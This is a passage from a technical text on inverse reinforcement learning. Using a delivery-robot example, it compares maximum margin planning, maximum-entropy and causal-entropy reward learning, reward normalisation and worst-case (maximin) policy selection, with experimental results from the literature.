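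Keeping the policy avoids this problem. If a policy matches the demonstrator's feature totals in deployment, it earns the same as the demonstrated behaviour would under every reward of this form, so its safety margin is zero. Like option A, it gives up whatever might be gained from C.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on grids of 128 by 128 cells, which they divided into 64 square regions. Each region had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward, and 30 per cent of moves failed and went in a random direction. The method came close to the demonstrator's performance with only a few demonstrated trajectories. Copying the demonstrator's actions, and guessing in states the demonstrator had not visited, required far more trajectories to do as well.

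In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible. The learner had 15 features, including the lane and the distance to the nearest car. After 30 rounds the researchers chose a policy for each style by inspection, and the chosen policy reproduced the style in every case. For careful driving, the demonstrator and the learned policy both spent 60 per cent of the time in the right-hand lane. The demonstrator never crashed, and the policy had a collision figure of 0.0001.

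The learned weights were mostly sensible, with −0.08 on collisions for the careful style and +0.23 for the aggressive one. The fifth style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars, which meant hitting any that were in the way. For this style, the learned weight was +0.009 on collisions and 0.81 on the middle lane. The demonstrator was indifferent to collisions, but an agent maximising this reward would seek them out whenever doing so didn't reduce the rest of its reward.

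### Maximum margin planning

Feature matching assumes that one agent is pursuing one reward in one environment. A robotics team often has example routes on many maps, with different starts and goals, and needs good routes on maps that have no examples. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) treat this as a prediction problem. They look for weights that make a planner reproduce the example routes, without claiming that the demonstrator has a reward.

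Let yᵢ be the demonstrated route in example i, f(y) the feature totals of a route y, and L(y) a loss that measures how far y departs from the demonstration. The simplest form of their quadratic programme is:

minimise ½‖w‖² + K · (average of ζᵢ over the examples)

subject to w · f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w · f(y) + L(y) for every route y on map i

The demonstrated route must beat each alternative by a margin equal to that alternative's loss, so the required margin is small for a route that strays by one cell and large for a route through a building. The slack ζᵢ allows an example to violate the constraint, with a penalty weighted by K. Minimising the length of w subject to fixed margins is equivalent to maximising the margin for weights of a fixed length.

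A map has too many routes to check one by one, but the constraint holds for all of them if it holds for the route with the highest w · f(y) + L(y). An ordinary planner can find that route once the loss is added to the reward. The algorithm plans this route, compares its feature totals with those of the demonstrated route, and lowers the weight of any feature that the planned route has more of. It repeats this on every map until the weights settle. Ratliff and colleagues also prove that if maps arrive one at a time and some weights satisfy every constraint without slack, the learner's total loss after n maps grows little faster than the square root of n.

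Their first experiment used colour features from a satellite image. The learner planned routes along roads in another part of the map when trained on a single example that followed a road, and routes that stayed hidden when trained on one that kept to the trees. The second experiment used laser measurements from a helicopter. The learned routes often matched the human's, and where they differed they still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass. A classifier that predicted the next step was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time but produced poor routes. A trainer who labelled regions by hand as low-cost or high-cost also got worse routes, despite having already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning. The team showed most of these results as pictures, with one plot of the loss on unseen terrain.

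In the robot example, if N and B each have a loss of 1, the constraints are a ≥ 1 and a − b ≥ 1, and the shortest weight vector that meets them is (1, 0). The robot then picks C, as it does under Ng and Russell's penalised programme. If the designer instead counts B as twice as bad a mistake as N, the second constraint becomes a − b ≥ 2, the shortest vector is (1, −1), and the robot picks A. The robot switches from C to A when the loss for B exceeds 4/3. The demonstrations don't determine the loss for B, so the designer has to choose it.

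### What the margin protects

A positive margin guarantees that an agent maximising the selected reward in training does what the demonstrator did, and it leaves room for error. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that must estimate the transition probabilities from data. They minimise the L1 size of the reward, subject to a gap of at least 1 in every state. If estimation shifts each coefficient in Ng and Russell's condition by at most ε, it shifts a gap by at most ε times the size of the reward. A reward of size M with gaps of 1 therefore allows errors up to 1/M, so the smallest reward allows the largest errors.

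The amount of data this takes depends on β, the largest gap that a reward of total size 1 can produce in every state at once. Komanduru and Honorio prove that, for n states and k actions, a number of samples proportional to n² log(nk)/β² is enough. If β is zero, the demonstrated action can at best tie with another action in some state, and no finite amount of data is enough.

They compared their programme with Ng and Russell's on randomly generated problems, 30 with five states and five actions and 30 with seven of each. Both methods used the same estimated transitions, and a method succeeded if the demonstrated policy was optimal for its reward under the true transitions. Their programme succeeded almost every time once it had about as many samples as the theorem requires, while Ng and Russell's succeeded far less often. A likely reason is that Ng and Russell's programme maximises the sum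 of the gaps, so its solution can have a gap of zero in one state if that allows a larger gap in another. Even a tiny estimation error can then make the zero gap negative.

This protection does not extend to a changed environment, because the margin counts only alternatives that existed in training, and C was not among them. With the reward (1, 0), the robot chooses C, which has an exploitability of 3 and a safety margin of −3. If C involved ten crossings, the robot would still choose it, and the exploitability would be 10. With the reward (1, −1), the robot chooses A, which has a safety margin of zero but an exploitability of 4. So different versions of the same rule put the robot at opposite ends of the trade-off between missed gains and new damage.

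The hall with two rooms shows the same limit. In training, going right beats going left by 1 under both the true reward and the shaped one, so the margin can't separate them. The L1 penalty can, because the absolute rewards add up to 1 for the true reward and 20 for the shaped one. But it selects the true reward here only because that reward happens to consist of small numbers.

Ng and Russell chose their criteria for convenience, and Komanduru and Honorio describe them as choices that make the solution unique. No behavioural model in common use implies that people's true rewards make their rejected options as bad as possible. For example, a driver may take a route that is only a minute faster than the next. *Inverse optimal control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* makes a related criticism of this family of algorithms, which is that they recover a way of acting and do not really aim to recover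 the cost function behind it. This is not a problem for Abbeel and Ng, or for Ratliff and colleagues, because their goal was good behaviour in familiar conditions.

### Norms and units

A margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the reward, which can be measured in several ways. The choice of measure made no difference in the smallest-reward calculation above, because N required a to be at least 1, and b = 0 then gave the smallest reward that met the margin over B. If B is the only alternative in training, the only constraint is a − b ≥ 1, and the answer depends on both the measure of size and the units.

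| Measure of size | Crossings counted singly | Crossings counted in tens |
|---|---|---|
| Length (L2 norm) | (0.5, −0.5): picks A | (0.99, −0.01): picks C |
| Sum of absolute values (L1 norm) | tie from (1, 0) to (0, −1): A or C | (1, 0): picks C |
| Largest gap with both weights between −1 and 1 | (1, −1): picks A | (1, −0.1): picks C |

The second column restates each reward per single crossing, so the two columns are comparable. Under the L2 norm with single crossings, the rule attributes the choice of A equally to liking parcels and disliking crossings. When crossings are counted in tens, option B contains only 0.1 of a unit. A large weight on that small quantity would add a lot to the length of w and little to the gap, so the rule attributes the choice almost entirely to liking parcels. The demonstrator, the options and the true reward are the same in both columns, which differ only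 in the unit used to count crossings.

*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) reports the same effect in an experiment with five randomly built features. With the original features, a maximum-margin learner eventually caught up with the best methods. It did badly after a linear transformation of the features, even though the true reward was just as easy to express. The transformation hardly affected a method that uses natural gradients, which adjust each step to the geometry of the problem.

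Engineers can reduce the arbitrariness by rescaling every feature to a common range, as Abbeel and Ng do when they keep each feature between 0 and 1, but someone still has to decide what counts as the top of the range. Ratliff and colleagues suggest a more open remedy, penalising the distance of w from a prior guess instead of from zero. If the designer guesses (0, −1), meaning that parcels are worth nothing and crossings do harm, the original constraints with N and B give (1, −1), which corrects the guess about parcels and keeps the one about crossings. Penalising distance from zero also relies on a guess, that anything the demonstrations don't settle has no value.

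All these methods also need the right features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum of the features, performance falls in proportion to the difference. When no weighted sum fits, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* replaces it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit almost any smooth function.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

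Suppose the robot's demonstrator picks A eight times out of ten and mistakenly picks B the other two times. A learner that treats this mixture as exactly optimal must conclude that A and B are equally good, so a = b and the demonstrator likes crossings as much as parcels. Every non-zero reward that still fits is (1, 1) or a scaled-down copy of it, so the robot picks C. If the demonstrator also mistakenly picks N once, only the zero reward fits, and it contains no information about what the demonstrator prefers.

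Adding slack fixes much of this problem. With the same eight and two choices and a loss of 1 for every departure, maximum margin planning gives (1, 0) whenever K is at least 5/3, the same result as for a demonstrator who never makes mistakes. The version of the rule in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also adds slack to Ng and Russell's constraints, with a margin of 1 that each demonstrated action can fall short of for a penalty.

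Zhu and colleagues deal with a different kind of inconsistency, in which the demonstrator's goal changes. In their test, a snake on a 48-by-48 grid chases a reward that moves each time the snake reaches it, so no fixed reward explains all 2,022 recorded moves. They cut the record at each change of goal and fitted a reward to each piece, using only the states that the snake visited. This located the reward correctly every time and predicted 94 per cent of the moves. However, they supplied the cut points themselves, and the method does not handle random slips within a piece.

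Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't require an optimal demonstrator, but the learner reproduces the demonstrator's faults. If the demonstrator chooses A eight times in ten and B twice, a learner that matches its feature totals earns an average of 0.6 under the reward (1, −1), while always choosing A would earn 1. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire later recast the matching problem as a game in which the learner can do better than the demonstrator.

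Slack makes the rule treat the demonstrations roughly as a majority vote, because for any share of B below one half, a large enough K gives (1, 0). The rule then selects the same reward whether the demonstrator picks B 40 per cent of the time or once in a thousand times, losing information that a softmax model would use. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the demonstrations to update a probability distribution over rewards, and report strong improvements over the earlier heuristics. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with records of real driving, which are noisy throughout. They kept Abbeel and Ng's matching of feature totals but replaced the margin with a probability for every route. The margin reappears only in the limit as the noise goes to zero.

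## The maximum-entropy reward

Many behaviours can usually match the demonstrator's feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng gave no reason to prefer any one of them. Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the greatest entropy, which favours one path over another only as much as matching those totals requires.

### From entropy to reward weights

Suppose first that transitions are deterministic. A behaviour is then a probability P(ζ) for each path ζ. Let f(ζ) list the feature totals of a path and f̃ the average totals in the demonstrations. The rule is:

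maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

Give the feature constraints a list of multipliers θ and the last constraint a multiplier ν. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + ν = 0, and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all paths.

The multipliers act as reward weights, in units where λ is 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with 1 more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

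Maximum likelihood gives the same weights. Under this formula, the average log-probability of the demonstrations is θ · f̃ − log Z(θ). Its gradient is f̃ minus the model's expected feature totals, so the log-probability peaks where the two match. To fit the weights, an algorithm computes the expected totals under the current weights, raises the weight of each feature whose total is higher in the demonstrations, lowers the others, and repeats.

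Suppose the delivery robot's demonstrator averages 0.7 parcels and 0.1 crossings per decision. With only A, B and N available, these averages fix the probabilities at 70, 10 and 20 per cent, so there is no need to maximise entropy. If we add an option D that delivers one parcel and crosses one lawn, D could have any probability from 0 to 10 per cent and the averages would still match. Maximising entropy gives D a probability of 7 per cent, which is 0.7 × 0.1, as if delivering and crossing were independent.

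### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Their model of the Pittsburgh area's roads had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. They split the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on 7,403.

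The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Each trip had its own destination, but all trips shared one set of weights. To save time, the team compared each route with a limited class of reasonably good routes instead of every possible one. Each model then predicted the route of a test trip from its start and destination.

| Model | Distance shared with the true route | Trips matched to at least 90% | Average log-probability |
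|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Boltzmann, likeliest route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann weights, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did significantly better on all three measures. The gap in log-probability means maximum entropy typically gave the driver's actual route 2.9 times the probability that the Boltzmann model did.

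The Boltzmann model's weakness is that it divides probability among the roads at each junction, not among whole routes. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road. A Boltzmann driver picks between the two first roads with equal probability, so the separate route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. On the return trip, the driver meets the junctions in a different order, so the percentages change. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

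Maximum entropy leads the best Boltzmann variant by about one percentage point of distance and maximum margin planning by 3.5 points. The test also used the same road network where the drivers had been observed. It supports the weights as a summary of these drivers' choices on familiar roads, including trips to new destinations, but it doesn't show how well the weights would predict routes after a major change to the network.

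### Random transitions and causal entropy

When transitions are random, a path depends on chance as well as the agent's choices. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) splits the entropy of whole paths into the entropy of the agent's actions and the entropy of the transitions. Maximising the sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes, whether or not the demonstrator likes risk.

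The 2008 model handled randomness by multiplying each path's weight by the probability of its transitions, on the assumption that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the danger with an agent that can take a safe path or a shortcut that ends badly half the time. If the safe path has a reward of 0, the good ending 2 and the bad ending −100, then the safe path has weight 1, the good ending has weight 0.5 × e², or about 3.7, and the bad ending has almost none. The model therefore predicts that the agent will take the shortcut 79 per cent of the time, although the shortcut's average return is −49. This happens because the model treats the good ending as if the agent could choose it, with only log 2 subtracted from its reward.

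Causal entropy removes the fault by counting only the agent's own choices:

H = Σₜ γᵗ · (entropy of the action at step t, given the state at step t)

Each term in the causal entropy depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. Maximising causal entropy while matching the feature totals gives the softmax formula for a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, with θ · f(s,a) as the reward. In the example, the formula compares an average of −49 with 0, so it almost never predicts the shortcut. If transitions are deterministic, the two kinds of entropy give the same answer.

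Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact justification for the older formula. Among all path distributions that match the features, it gives the one closest to what the transitions alone would produce, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how far one distribution is from another. The formula is therefore a coherent statistical model of paths, but an agent may be unable to follow it, since no policy can make a coin land heads 79 per cent of the time. They also found that the published algorithms only approximated the expected visits to each state, and that computing these exactly recovered rewards better.

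Random transitions can also make feature matching and maximum likelihood give different results when data is limited. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the two agree given unlimited data, and on any data set if transitions are deterministic. Suppose the wind happened to push a demonstrator onto the lawn unusually often. Matching the recorded totals treats some of that bad luck as a preference for lawns, while maximum likelihood scores only the actions the demonstrator took in each state. But the likelihood can have several local peaks when transitions are random, whereas the matching problem remains convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. It is an open question whether any method is both statistically optimal and fast to compute in such environments.

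### Reading preferences from mistakes

Return to the robot's three training options, with A chosen 70 per cent of the time, B 10 and N 20. N is worth zero, so the odds against N give the weights directly:

a = ln(0.7/0.2) = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25

b = ln(0.1/0.2) = ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

The weights are in units of λ, so the earlier limits of −1 and 1 do not apply. In deployment, A is worth 1.25, C is worth 2a + 3b ≈ 0.43 and N is worth 0. A robot that maximises this reward picks A, while one that keeps the demonstrator's randomness picks A 58 per cent of the time, C 25 per cent and N 17 per cent.

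The lawn's value depends entirely on how often the demonstrator makes one mistake, B, rather than the other, N. If their frequencies are swapped, the demonstrator still picks A 70 per cent of the time, but a crossing is now worth +0.69. C's value rises to 5.97, against 1.95 for A, and the softmax robot picks C 98 per cent of the time. A far smaller change alters what the maximising robot does, because C is already worth more than A if the demonstrator picks B 12 per cent of the time and N 18 per cent.

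With a hundred demonstrations, the number of B choices varies by chance by about three either way, so chance could easily produce a shift of two. C's advantage over A is a + 3b, or −0.83 here. By standard large-sample theory, the estimate of this advantage has a standard error of about 1.3 after a hundred demonstrations. The designer would need about a thousand demonstrations for the gap to be twice its standard error.

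Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. In deterministic environments, where the softmax model is correct, no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. However, they measure the error in a norm that counts each combination of weights according to how much it affects behaviour in training. By that measure, the robot's expected squared error after a hundred demonstrations is 0.02. But the squared error in C's advantage over A is about 1.7, because C multiplies the least certain weight by three. The learner can therefore imitate the demonstrator well in training long before it can tell whether C is better than A.

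More data also can't correct a wrong assumption about how an option's value affects how often it is chosen. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), Eysenbach and Levine review evidence that many animals, including people, choose options with probability proportional to their utility. If the robot's demonstrator chose this way, rather than in proportion to the exponential of utility, A, B and N would have utilities in the ratio 7 : 1 : 2. Measured from N, a parcel would be worth +5 and a crossing −1. On that scale C is worth 7 and A is worth 5, so the maximising robot picks C.

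If a cautious designer concludes from the record only that A was the best option in training, the feasible set is the polygon from the first section. Over that set, always choosing A has an exploitability of 4 and a safety margin of 0. The softmax mixture has an exploitability of 3.15, close to C's, and a safety margin of −0.76 when the benchmark is always choosing A. Mixing in some C reduces the largest missed gain but exposes the designer to some damage.

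### When the demonstrator never errs

If the demonstrator always picks A, there are no mistakes to compare. The likelihood keeps rising as a and a − b grow, so no finite weights maximize it. Programmers usually add a penalty, such as (ε/2)(a² + b²), to the average negative log-likelihood. As ε shrinks towards zero, the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges.

The limit is the maximum-margin direction. With large weights, the negative log-likelihood is close to exp(−a) + exp(−(a − b)), with one term for each rejected option. The term for the option with the smaller gap dominates the sum, so for weights of a given length, the best direction makes the smallest gap as large as possible. In this example that direction is (1, 0), and the robot again chooses C.

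A strong penalty keeps the weights small, so B and N count about equally as rejected options and the direction is close to (1, −0.5). C is then worth less than A, and the robot chooses A instead. It switches from A to C when ε falls below about 0.076, and the designer cannot tell from the demonstrations which side of that value to pick.

### One behaviour, many rewards

Maximising entropy selects a single behaviour, but it determines the reward behind that behaviour only up to potential shaping. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established this result in 2002. The weights in the taxi model look unique because 22 road features can express few of the possible shapings. In such models, the choice of features partly determines which reward is selected. When the reward can be any function of state and action, the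 designer has to add an explicit condition to select one.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a general form for such conditions, called normalisations:

Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) in every state s

The designer chooses both μ, a reference policy, and g, a known function. If μ always takes one action, the condition is the economists' anchor. If μ is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each state must sum to zero. Records of outcomes can also supply g. In medicine, for instance, the average result of standard care in each state could set the average reward there. Van der Laan and colleagues cover another version, which fixes the long-run value of the reference policy.

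Any such condition picks out exactly one reward, and the calculation takes three steps:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's policy π, which is an ordinary classification problem.
2. Treat log π(a|s) − g(s) as a reward and compute Q(s,a), the value of taking a and then following μ.
3. Set r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(a′|s) Q(s,a′) + g(s).

The second step is a linear problem that standard regression methods can solve. An earlier method, DeepPQR, needed an anchor action that the demonstrator takes often. In experiments, the newer method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR and stayed accurate as the number of actions grew.

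In the hall with two rooms, the designer's choice determines which reward the learner recovers. Suppose the reward for going right is fixed at 1 and the reward for leaving R at 0. The learner then recovers the true reward if the designer sets the reward for leaving L at 0, and the shaped reward if the designer sets it at −10. Both rewards fit the training data perfectly, but they lead to opposite actions once the wall moves.

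Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to carry a normalised reward into an environment with different transitions or discounting. The obvious procedure estimates the reward first and then plans as if the estimate were exact, so errors in the estimate carry over into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations of both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of those errors. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. The method improves only the estimation, because with unlimited data both procedures reach the same answer, which is wrong if the normalisation is wrong.

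A designer can also ask for the simplest reward that fits. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) does this for goals that may change over time, where every time step adds its own ambiguity. One rule picks the reward that changes least often. The algorithm works backwards from the final step, extending an interval for as long as one fixed reward can explain the behaviour in it, then starting a new one. This greedy method provably finds the fewest possible changes in polynomial time. A second rule looks for the fewest features whose weighted sums explain the behaviour at every step, and the paper uses an approximation to find them. In grid worlds, the recovered rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those of existing methods. These rules are a good choice when real goals change rarely or depend on few features.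 As with the L1 penalty under maximum margin, the data cannot confirm that the true reward is the simplest one.

### Two guarantees and their limits

Researchers sometimes defend maximum entropy as the cautious choice. Two theorems support them, each for a particular kind of worst case.

Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid proved the first result, about prediction, in 2004. A forecaster assigns a probability q(ζ) to every path. An adversary then picks the true distribution from all those that match the feature totals, and the forecaster's loss is −log q(ζ) for the path that occurs. If q is the maximum-entropy distribution, the expected loss is log Z(θ) − θ · f̃ whatever the adversary picks, because it depends only on the average features. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if the true distribution is the maximum-entropy one, so maximum entropy has the lowest worst-case expected loss.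 With option D available, its expected loss is 0.94 whether the demonstrator never picks D or picks it 10 per cent of the time, while a forecaster who gives D zero probability incurs an infinite loss the first time the demonstrator picks it.

Brian Ziebart and others extended the theorem to conditional predictions, which causal entropy requires. In both versions, the adversary chooses how the demonstrator behaves in training, and the loss measures how poorly that behavior is forecast, so it doesn't include damage to a lawn in deployment.

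The second theorem does concern rewards. For any two distributions π and q over actions, −Σ π(a) log q(a) is at least the entropy of π, with equality when q = π. In other words, H(π) is the minimum over q of −Σ π(a) log q(a). Multiplying by λ and adding the expected reward to both sides gives

Σ π(a) r(a) + λH(π) = min over q of Σ π(a) · [r(a) − λ log q(a)]

The right-hand side is the return when an adversary, who sees the policy, replaces r with the worst reward of the form r − λ log q. The softmax policy maximises the left-hand side, so it is the best policy against this adversary. Eysenbach and Levine proved the result for longer problems, which follows from applying the identity in every state. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to other penalties, building on a theorem by Husain and colleagues.

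The adversary in this version is oddly generous. Since −log q is never negative, every reward on offer is at least as high as r. Brekelmans and colleagues get a more natural version by measuring entropy relative to a reference policy π₀. With a uniform π₀ this only subtracts a constant and leaves the best policy unchanged; with other references it is the KL penalty familiar from language-model training. The adversary may now cut the reward of each action by Δ(a), where a negative Δ(a) is a raise, provided that

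Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1.

Lowering one option's reward therefore requires raising another's. The worst permitted change for the robot's softmax policy lowers A from 1.25 to 0.70 and raises C from 0.43 and N from 0 to 0.70, which leaves the robot indifferent between its options. The policy earns at least 0.70 on average under every reward that meets the condition.

How far the permitted rewards can lie from the selected reward depends on λ, whereas the feasible set depends on what the demonstrator did. With three options and λ = 1, no permitted reward can cut an option's value by more than ln 3, about 1.1. Moving from the selected reward to the corner (0, −1) cuts C by 3.4, so that corner is not permitted. The mixture earns −0.76 there and 0.33 under (1, −1), both below the supposed floor of 0.70. The corner (1, 1) is permitted, and the mixture earns 1.85 there. But C would have earned 5,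 a regret of 3.15, so the guarantee on return puts no useful limit on regret.

Raising λ enlarges the set of permitted rewards but lowers the guaranteed return and makes behaviour more random. Brekelmans and colleagues show this trade-off in a grid world with a prize worth 5 and a penalty of 1 for each step in water. Eysenbach and Levine tested the theorem on ten problems with five options each, and the softmax policy converged to the best worst-case return. Their adversary chose only from the set in the theorem, so the test confirms the identity but gives no evidence about other rewards. In a follow-up, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), they extend the guarantee to some changes in the transitions. They acknowledge that the set of covered changes is not always simple and that someone still has to choose λ.

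The floor of 0.70 and its extensions apply only to an agent that keeps randomising in deployment. Eysenbach and Levine point out that many researchers train with an entropy bonus and then evaluate the deterministic version of the policy. A robot that simply maximises the reward with weights 1.25 and −0.69 chooses A every time, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

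## The worst-case rule: the best guaranteed return

The worst-case rule chooses a policy directly, without first settling on a reward. It rates each policy by the lowest return that the policy earns under any reward in the feasible set F, and picks the policy with the highest rating:

max over policies π of [min over r in F of J(π, r)]

The rule produces a maximin policy. It is Wald's criterion with the reward functions that fit the data in place of states of the world. In deployment, A and N each guarantee a return of 0, while C guarantees only −3, so the delivery robot chooses A, N, or any mixture of the two.

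The rule works like a game against an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the fitting reward that gives that policy the lowest return. If the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded and the agent may randomise, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the order of play makes no difference, so the best guarantee equals the best available return under the least favourable reward. The rule still has to return a policy rather than that reward, because an agent that optimises the reward can choose a policy with a worse guarantee. For example, the zero reward is one of the robot's least favourable rewards, and it makes C optimal too.

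The zero reward also means that no policy can guarantee more than 0. If the designer knows from outside the data that a parcel is worth at least 0.2, A guarantees 0.2 while N still guarantees 0, so the two no longer tie.

### Independent and linked rewards

The calculation is easiest when the reward for each state and action can vary independently within its own limits. Visit counts are never negative, so the worst case for every policy is that each reward takes its lowest value. The maximin policy is therefore the best policy for those lowest values. An ordinary planner can find it, and there is always a deterministic policy that achieves the maximum.

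Demonstrations rarely leave rewards free to vary independently. In the robot's case, a single weight b sets the value of every crossing, and ignoring such links makes the rule too pessimistic. Suppose a route delivers one parcel, crosses two lawns and then mends the damage, which is worth −2b. The total is a + 2b − 2b = a, so the route guarantees 0, the lowest value of a. A planner that takes the lowest value at each step counts the crossings as −2, as if b were −1, and the mending as −2, as if b were 1. It rates the route at −4, although the route is worth at least 0 under every reward function that fits the data.

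When the links between rewards are linear inequalities, the feasible set is a polytope, and a linear programme over occupancy measures finds the maximin policy:

maximise z

subject to z ≤ Σ d(s,a) · r(s,a) for every reward r in F

Σ d(s,a) over actions a = p₀(s) + γ Σ T(s|s′,a′) · d(s′,a′) over all s′ and a′, for every state s

d(s,a) ≥ 0

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The first constraint makes z a guaranteed return and only needs to be checked at the corners of F. The second requires the agent's visits to a state to equal its starts there plus its discounted arrivals. Dividing d(s,a) by the sum of d over all actions in s gives the probability of choosing a in s. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that when the set of rewards is convex, a policy of this kind remains optimal even if the agent can observe its rewards as they arrive and adapt.

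The robot may need to randomise to get the best guaranteed return. Suppose it can choose only between C and M, the option of mending the lawn. C guarantees a return of at least −3, and M guarantees at least −2, which is its return when b is 1. If the robot picks C with probability 1/3 and M otherwise, its average return is 2a/3 − b/3. This is never negative in the feasible set, because a is at least 0 and at least b. The mixture has a better worst case than either option because C does well under the rewards where M does badly. The guarantee applies only to the average, so if the true reward is (0, −1), the robot still loses 3 whenever it picks C.

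### When the transitions are uncertain too

Much of this mathematics comes from research on robust MDPs, which usually treats the rewards as known and the transition probabilities as uncertain. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed efficient methods for problems where an adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. The planner can then work backwards one step at a time, as in an ordinary MDP, using the worst-case transition probabilities at each step. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that planning for the worst case in this way adds almost no computation.

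Without rectangularity, uncertain transitions are much harder to handle than uncertain rewards. The linear programme works because the set of possible occupancy measures is the same for every reward, but changing the transitions changes that set. The return is also no longer linear in what the adversary controls, because the same transition probability applies each time the agent comes back to a state.

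Even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. In a proof that Grand-Clément adapts, the agent earns 1 whenever it is in its home state, and the adversary chooses the transitions along a network to delay its return. The longest possible delay takes the agent through every other state once. Anyone who could compute the worst case could therefore tell whether the network contains a circuit through every state, a classic hard problem.

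The agent may also need memory. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one button leads to a state worth 1 and another to a state worth 0, and the agent then returns to the buttons. It doesn't know at first which button is which. The best policy without memory presses each button with probability 1/2 every time. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees a return of about 2.4. An agent that presses one at random, sees where it leads and presses the better one from then on guarantees about 4.3.

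*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) builds the set of transitions from data as a confidence region that contains the true transitions with a chosen probability. It also helped extend the efficient methods to a weaker form of rectangularity, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but its choices for different actions in that state can be linked. The best policy may then have to randomise. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) reports that these two forms of rectangularity are essentially the only structures that allow step-by-step planning in general. Its algorithms for the weaker form often take only a logarithmic factor longer than ordinary planning.

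Ou and Bi (2024) point out in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that rectangularity makes the problem tractable but the solution conservative. This happens for the same reason as in the lawn-mending route, where a separate worst case for each step added up to something no single reward could produce. A learner that is unsure only about the reward can avoid this conservatism. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) proves that a robust problem with linked uncertainty, intractable in general, can be solved in polynomial time if only the rewards are uncertain. A learner that is unsure about both the rewards and the transitions needs more restrictive assumptions. Grand-Clément proves that if rewards can depend on the next state, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even when the uncertainty in each state is separate.

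### A game against the reward

A designer often knows something about the reward before seeing any demonstration, such as that collisions are bad. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), build the worst-case rule on such knowledge. They define each feature so that more of it is never worse, for example by counting the time without a collision. The true weights w can then be any non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The demonstrations serve only as a benchmark:

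v* = max over mixed policies ψ of [min over w of (w · μ(ψ) − w · μE)]

As before, μ is the list of a policy's expected feature totals, and μE is the same list for the demonstrator. An agent with a mixed policy picks one ordinary policy at random at the start and follows it throughout.

The guaranteed gain v* is never negative. For any fixed w, the best policy does at least as well as the demonstrator, and by the minimax theorem the same holds in the worst case. If some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature, v* is positive. Abbeel and Ng's method can't achieve this gain because it matches the demonstrator's totals.

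An ordinary linear programme for this game would need a variable for every deterministic policy. Syed and Schapire instead use a multiplicative-weights algorithm:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights and compute its feature totals.
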